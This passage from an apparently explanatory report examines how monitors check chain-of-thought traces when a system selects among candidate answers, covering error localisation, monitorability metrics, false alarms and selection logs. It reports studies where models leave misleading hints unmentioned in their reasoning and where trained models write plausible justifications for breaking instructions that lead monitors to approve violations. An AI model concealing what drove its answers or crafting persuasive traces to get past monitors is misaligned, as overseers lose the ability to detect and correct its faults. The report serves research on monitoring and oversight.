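| 1 | 16 × 3 = 48 | 16 − 3 = 13 | 16 × 2 = 32 |
| 2 | 48 − 3 = 45 | 13 − 4 = 9 | (3 + 4) × 2 = 14 |
| 3 | 45 − 4 = 41 | 9 × 2 = 18 | 32 − 14 = 18 |
| 4 | 2 × 41 = 82 | | |

Every equation in the faulty trace is true, so a program that checks the arithmetic finds nothing wrong. The fault is easy to see next to the first sound trace, because one trace multiplies by the eggs eaten and the other subtracts them. But the two sound traces also diverge at step 1, so the first point of divergence narrows the search for an error only when the candidates follow the same plan. Agreement between candidates that use different methods is better confirmation, but their disagreements are harder to compare step by step.

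Reasoning paths can also diverge only after the original mistake. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) warns that the first visible inconsistency in a trace may result from an earlier error. If two candidates misread the question in the same way and then differ over a calculation, a monitor that starts from the difference will examine the calculation instead of the misreading.

Monitors could use help locating errors in a solution. When Yeadon and colleagues gave eight models single physics solutions without an answer key, the models identified the first false step in only 26.1% of the faulty solutions. They picked an earlier step in 14.7%, picked a later one in 20.9%, and missed the error in 38.3%. People find this hard too. In a pilot study, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error but only 43% of the time on the exact step.

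Strong models may be particularly likely to miss flaws in the reasoning they monitor. Ikram and colleagues gave models a student's flawed reasoning with the answer removed and asked them to continue it without correcting the mistake. Claude Opus 4.6 still reached the correct answer to the original problem 70.4% of the time. A monitor that repairs reasoning as it reads could overlook the fault, much as gpt-oss-120b did when it supplied a proof's missing argument and then approved the proof.

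Showing the monitor which answer won the vote could make it miss faults it would otherwise find. Yeadon and colleagues looked at 177 cases in which a monitor had located the fault exactly without help. When they told the monitor that the solution's wrong answer was known to be correct, it approved the solution in 98 of those cases. A majority vote is weaker evidence than being told that an answer is correct, so a vote would presumably have a smaller effect. It still seems safer for a monitor to judge each trace before it sees the votes.

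*Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses this order for a panel of models that all read the same trace. Each juror first lists faults independently, citing the steps involved. Then either the jurors debate their findings or one model merges them. On Hard2Verify, a set of advanced mathematics solutions with human labels for each step, a jury of three copies of gpt-oss-120b outscored Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by up to 12 points, although each copy alone scored below all three. GPT-5.4 alone still did slightly better than the jury. Since the jurors were copies of one model, the gain came from repeated reading and discussion, not from mixing models.

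### How researchers measure monitorability

Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can work out a property of a model's behaviour from its trace, such as whether a hint influenced the answer. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that it depends on the monitor as well as on the model that wrote the trace. In a 2025 paper, Korbak and colleagues argued that developers should preserve readable reasoning for monitors to use, and called for standard ways to measure monitorability.

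Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, proposed scoring reasoning traces from 0 to 4 on legibility, which is whether the user can follow the reasoning, and on coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. This is a third meaning of "coverage", unrelated to whether a pool contains a right candidate. A trace in a made-up language can have full coverage but no legibility, while one that says only "let's think about this" is legible but leaves out the reasoning behind the answer.

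A language model assigns the scores. Emmons and colleagues tested it on good traces that they had deliberately damaged. The legibility score fell when they encoded the text, and the coverage score fell when they deleted important steps. Five reasoning models scored between 97% and 100% of the maximum on legibility and between 95% and 99% on coverage. The imperfect traces included some from gpt-oss-120b that never derived the final answer and some from DeepSeek-R1 that switched to Chinese.

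These scores offer limited reassurance about selection, because the researchers rated only traces that reached right answers, and monitors are most needed for wrong ones. Neither score measures whether the reasoning is correct or whether the model used it. The scores are still an easy way to compare generators before adding them to a pool, since a model that skips steps leaves a monitor less reasoning to check.

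Guan and colleagues at OpenAI test monitors more directly. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses six of their evaluations, which are of three types:

- Intervention tests add something to the model's input, such as a hint, and ask whether the monitor can detect its influence in the trace.
- Process tests ask whether the trace reveals the steps needed to solve the task. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives the example of a problem that can't be solved without a particular theorem.
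- Outcome tests ask whether the monitor can predict a property of the final response.

For outcome tests, the score is the geometric mean of the share of real cases the monitor flags and the share of other cases it leaves alone. A monitor that flags 90% of real cases but leaves only 40% of the others alone scores √(0.9 × 0.4), or 60%, and one that flags everything scores zero. For process tests, the score is only the share of real cases flagged, so false alarms don't affect it.

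Intervention tests are harder to score, because a model given a hint might have chosen the same answer without it. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) handles this with

monitorability = share of successes flagged / share of successes caused by the hint, up to a maximum of 1

Suppose a model succeeds on 40% of attempts without a hint and 80% with one. At least half of the successes with the hint must be due to it, so a monitor that flags half of them gets the full score, even if it flags the wrong half. *Learning to Be Monitored* makes this objection and proposes measuring how many of the successes caused by the hint the monitor catches. This is harder because nobody can observe what a given attempt would have produced without the hint.

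### Do traces reflect what produced the answer?

If a trace leaves out what determined the answer, comparing it with other traces may not help. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 open-weight reasoning models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. In 10,506 cases, a model chose the wrong answer the hint favoured. Young then searched the model's thinking text and its final answer for words related to the hint.

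| Where the hint appears | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Thinking only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

A monitor that read only the answers would miss the hint in 67% of all cases, and in 63% of those where the thinking text mentioned it. The share of cases with the hint only in the thinking text varied by source model, from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. Models acknowledged the hint most often when it came from a professor.

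The percentages are rough because the search counted any of a few keywords. Words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation" can appear in a long trace for other reasons, while a paraphrase of the hint would go uncounted. Some of the models might also have picked the same wrong option without the hint, so hidden influence may not account for all of the 11.8%. *Lie to Me* (2026), a companion study, found that changing the classification method shifted the measured acknowledgment rate by 12.9 points. The gap between thinking and answer text is far larger than that, so a different method probably wouldn't reverse it.

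Even a trace that helps a model may not be a valid argument for its answer. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on artificial word problems where a program can check every step. On problems harder than those in training, up to 31.6% of right answers came with invalid traces. Over half of these traces had correct arithmetic and a proper format but used the wrong quantities.

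They also trained models on problems paired with traces from other problems. These models still answered 82% of problems correctly at the difficulty they had trained on, though most of the successes were on short problems. On problems beyond the training range, accuracy fell to about 17%, little better than always answering zero. This supports Emmons and colleagues' decision to measure monitorability only on difficult tasks. When a model can solve a problem without writing anything down, its trace may have little to do with the answer.

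Multiple traces are most informative for monitoring when someone controls how they differ. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that one trace is a single sample of what a model might have written, and that researchers should cut a trace at some point and regenerate the rest many times. One experiment used 40 questions on which a hint had led a model towards a wrong answer, each with a trace that never mentioned the hint. The researchers gave the same model the opening sentences of each trace, without the hint, and had it finish the reasoning 100 times. The model reached the hinted answer more often when it received more of the original trace.

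The rise was usually gradual rather than caused by a single sentence. The hint influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in traces written with the hint. A monitor reading one of these traces could easily find nothing wrong.

Ordinary candidate pools lack diversity in their prompts. If all the candidates come from the same prompt, a misleading detail in it can influence every one of them, whichever model writes them. To detect that influence, a system would have to generate some candidates with the suspect detail removed and compare the two groups.

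*Detection Is Not Enough* uses a similar comparison to test a single trace. It treats the trace as a small program, changes one number in the question, and compares the program's result with the model's new answer. When the price of eggs changed from $2 to $5, the faulty procedure in the earlier example gave 41 × 5 = 205, but the model answered 450. The test rejected 81.4% of the traces in which the model had misread the question or followed a wrong plan. It also rejected 45.5% of correct traces, perhaps because such a weak model often fails the changed question. A stronger model might answer more consistently, which would reduce false rejections.

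### More traces, more false alarms

Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 2% of sound traces, and the system stops whenever the monitor flags any trace. With eight sound traces, the chance of a false alarm is 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15%, if the monitor's mistakes are independent.

Real false-alarm rates can be much higher. Among the monitors that Yeadon and colleagues tested without an answer key, Claude Fable 5 flagged 3.9% of sound solutions and Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 17.8%. If false alarms were independent, the chance of flagging at least one of eight sound traces would be 27% for Claude Fable 5 and 79% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures are somewhat too high, because a monitor that wrongly flags one trace is likely to flag similar ones, so the false alarms would fall on fewer problems.

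Monitors can also flag a response for mentioning something suspicious when the model did nothing wrong. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, put misleading cues in prompts and recorded how often a monitor flagged the response and how often the model kept its original answer. Their measure of oversensitivity multiplies the two rates, and it reached 54.7% for Qwen3-14B. This only approximates how often false alarms occur, because it assumes that the monitor flags responses equally often whether the model kept or changed its answer. A trace that openly considers a cue and rejects it is desirable, but a pool of eight responses gives an oversensitive monitor more such traces to flag.

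A system can limit false alarms by acting only on alarms about the selected trace. The monitor can still compare that trace with the rejected candidates, but a fault in one of them doesn't block the answer.

The selected trace needs particular attention because selection may favour traces that read well. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained small Llama models to behave in ways that conflicted with instructions they later received. The models increasingly wrote plausible justifications for breaking the instructions. A monitor of the same size sometimes recognised a violation from the answer alone, then approved it after reading the trace. The traces misled a stronger monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in at most two of about 60 cases.

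Howe and Carroll studied training, not selection, but a selector that gives high scores to persuasive text could have a similar effect. Suppose that 30% of wrong candidates are persuasive, and a monitor catches 30% of those and 90% of the others. In a random sample of wrong candidates, it catches 72%. If the selector returns a wrong candidate only when it is persuasive, the monitor catches only 30% of the wrong answers that people receive. Anyone testing a monitor should therefore use selected traces. A monitor built on the same model as the verifier is a poor choice because the same text may persuade both.

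### What a selector should record

A monitor can compare candidates only if the system keeps them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that when several agents contribute to a decision, no single log captures the full chain of reasoning. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) adds that monitoring often doesn't capture whether an agent's selections were appropriate given the information it had. Neither sets out a format for selection logs, and there doesn't seem to be a standard one. The needs of a monitor suggest at least the following:

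| Record | What a reviewer can check with it |
|---|---|
| Every candidate, with its thinking text where available | Whether the selector rejected a better answer |
| Each candidate's source model, version and prompt | Whether agreeing candidates share a model or a misleading input |
| Every score or verdict, including missing ones | Whether one extreme score or a failed check decided the result |
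| The selection rule, thresholds and random tie-breaks | Whether the same records lead to the same choice again |
| The reason for the choice, and any dissent | Which evidence favoured the winner over the runner-up |

A developer who discards rejected candidates cannot find out how often the verifier rejects right answers. Keeping them also lets the developer replay old decisions under a different rule, as Li and Li did with published attempts.

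When a fixed rule selects the answer, the log can record the exact reason for the choice. In the earlier example with six candidates, it could record that answer C won a score-weighted vote by 1.3 to 0.9. When a language model selects the answer, its written reason is another reasoning trace and may omit what actually determined the choice, such as the order of the candidates. If the log also includes that order and the model's choice with the order reversed, a reviewer can check the written reason against them.

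The reports from Wang and colleagues' jury are a good model for recording dissent. They list each fault with its step numbers, a quotation from the trace, a severity rating and an explanation. After a debate, the report adds the jury's confidence and any views that didn't win agreement. The explanations seem to be useful. When a model retried 877 flagged solutions to contest problems, it got 76.2% right with the explanations and severity ratings, and 71.2% when it saw only which steps were at fault. Wang and colleagues haven't tested whether the explanations are accurate, so a reviewer should check them against the quoted steps.
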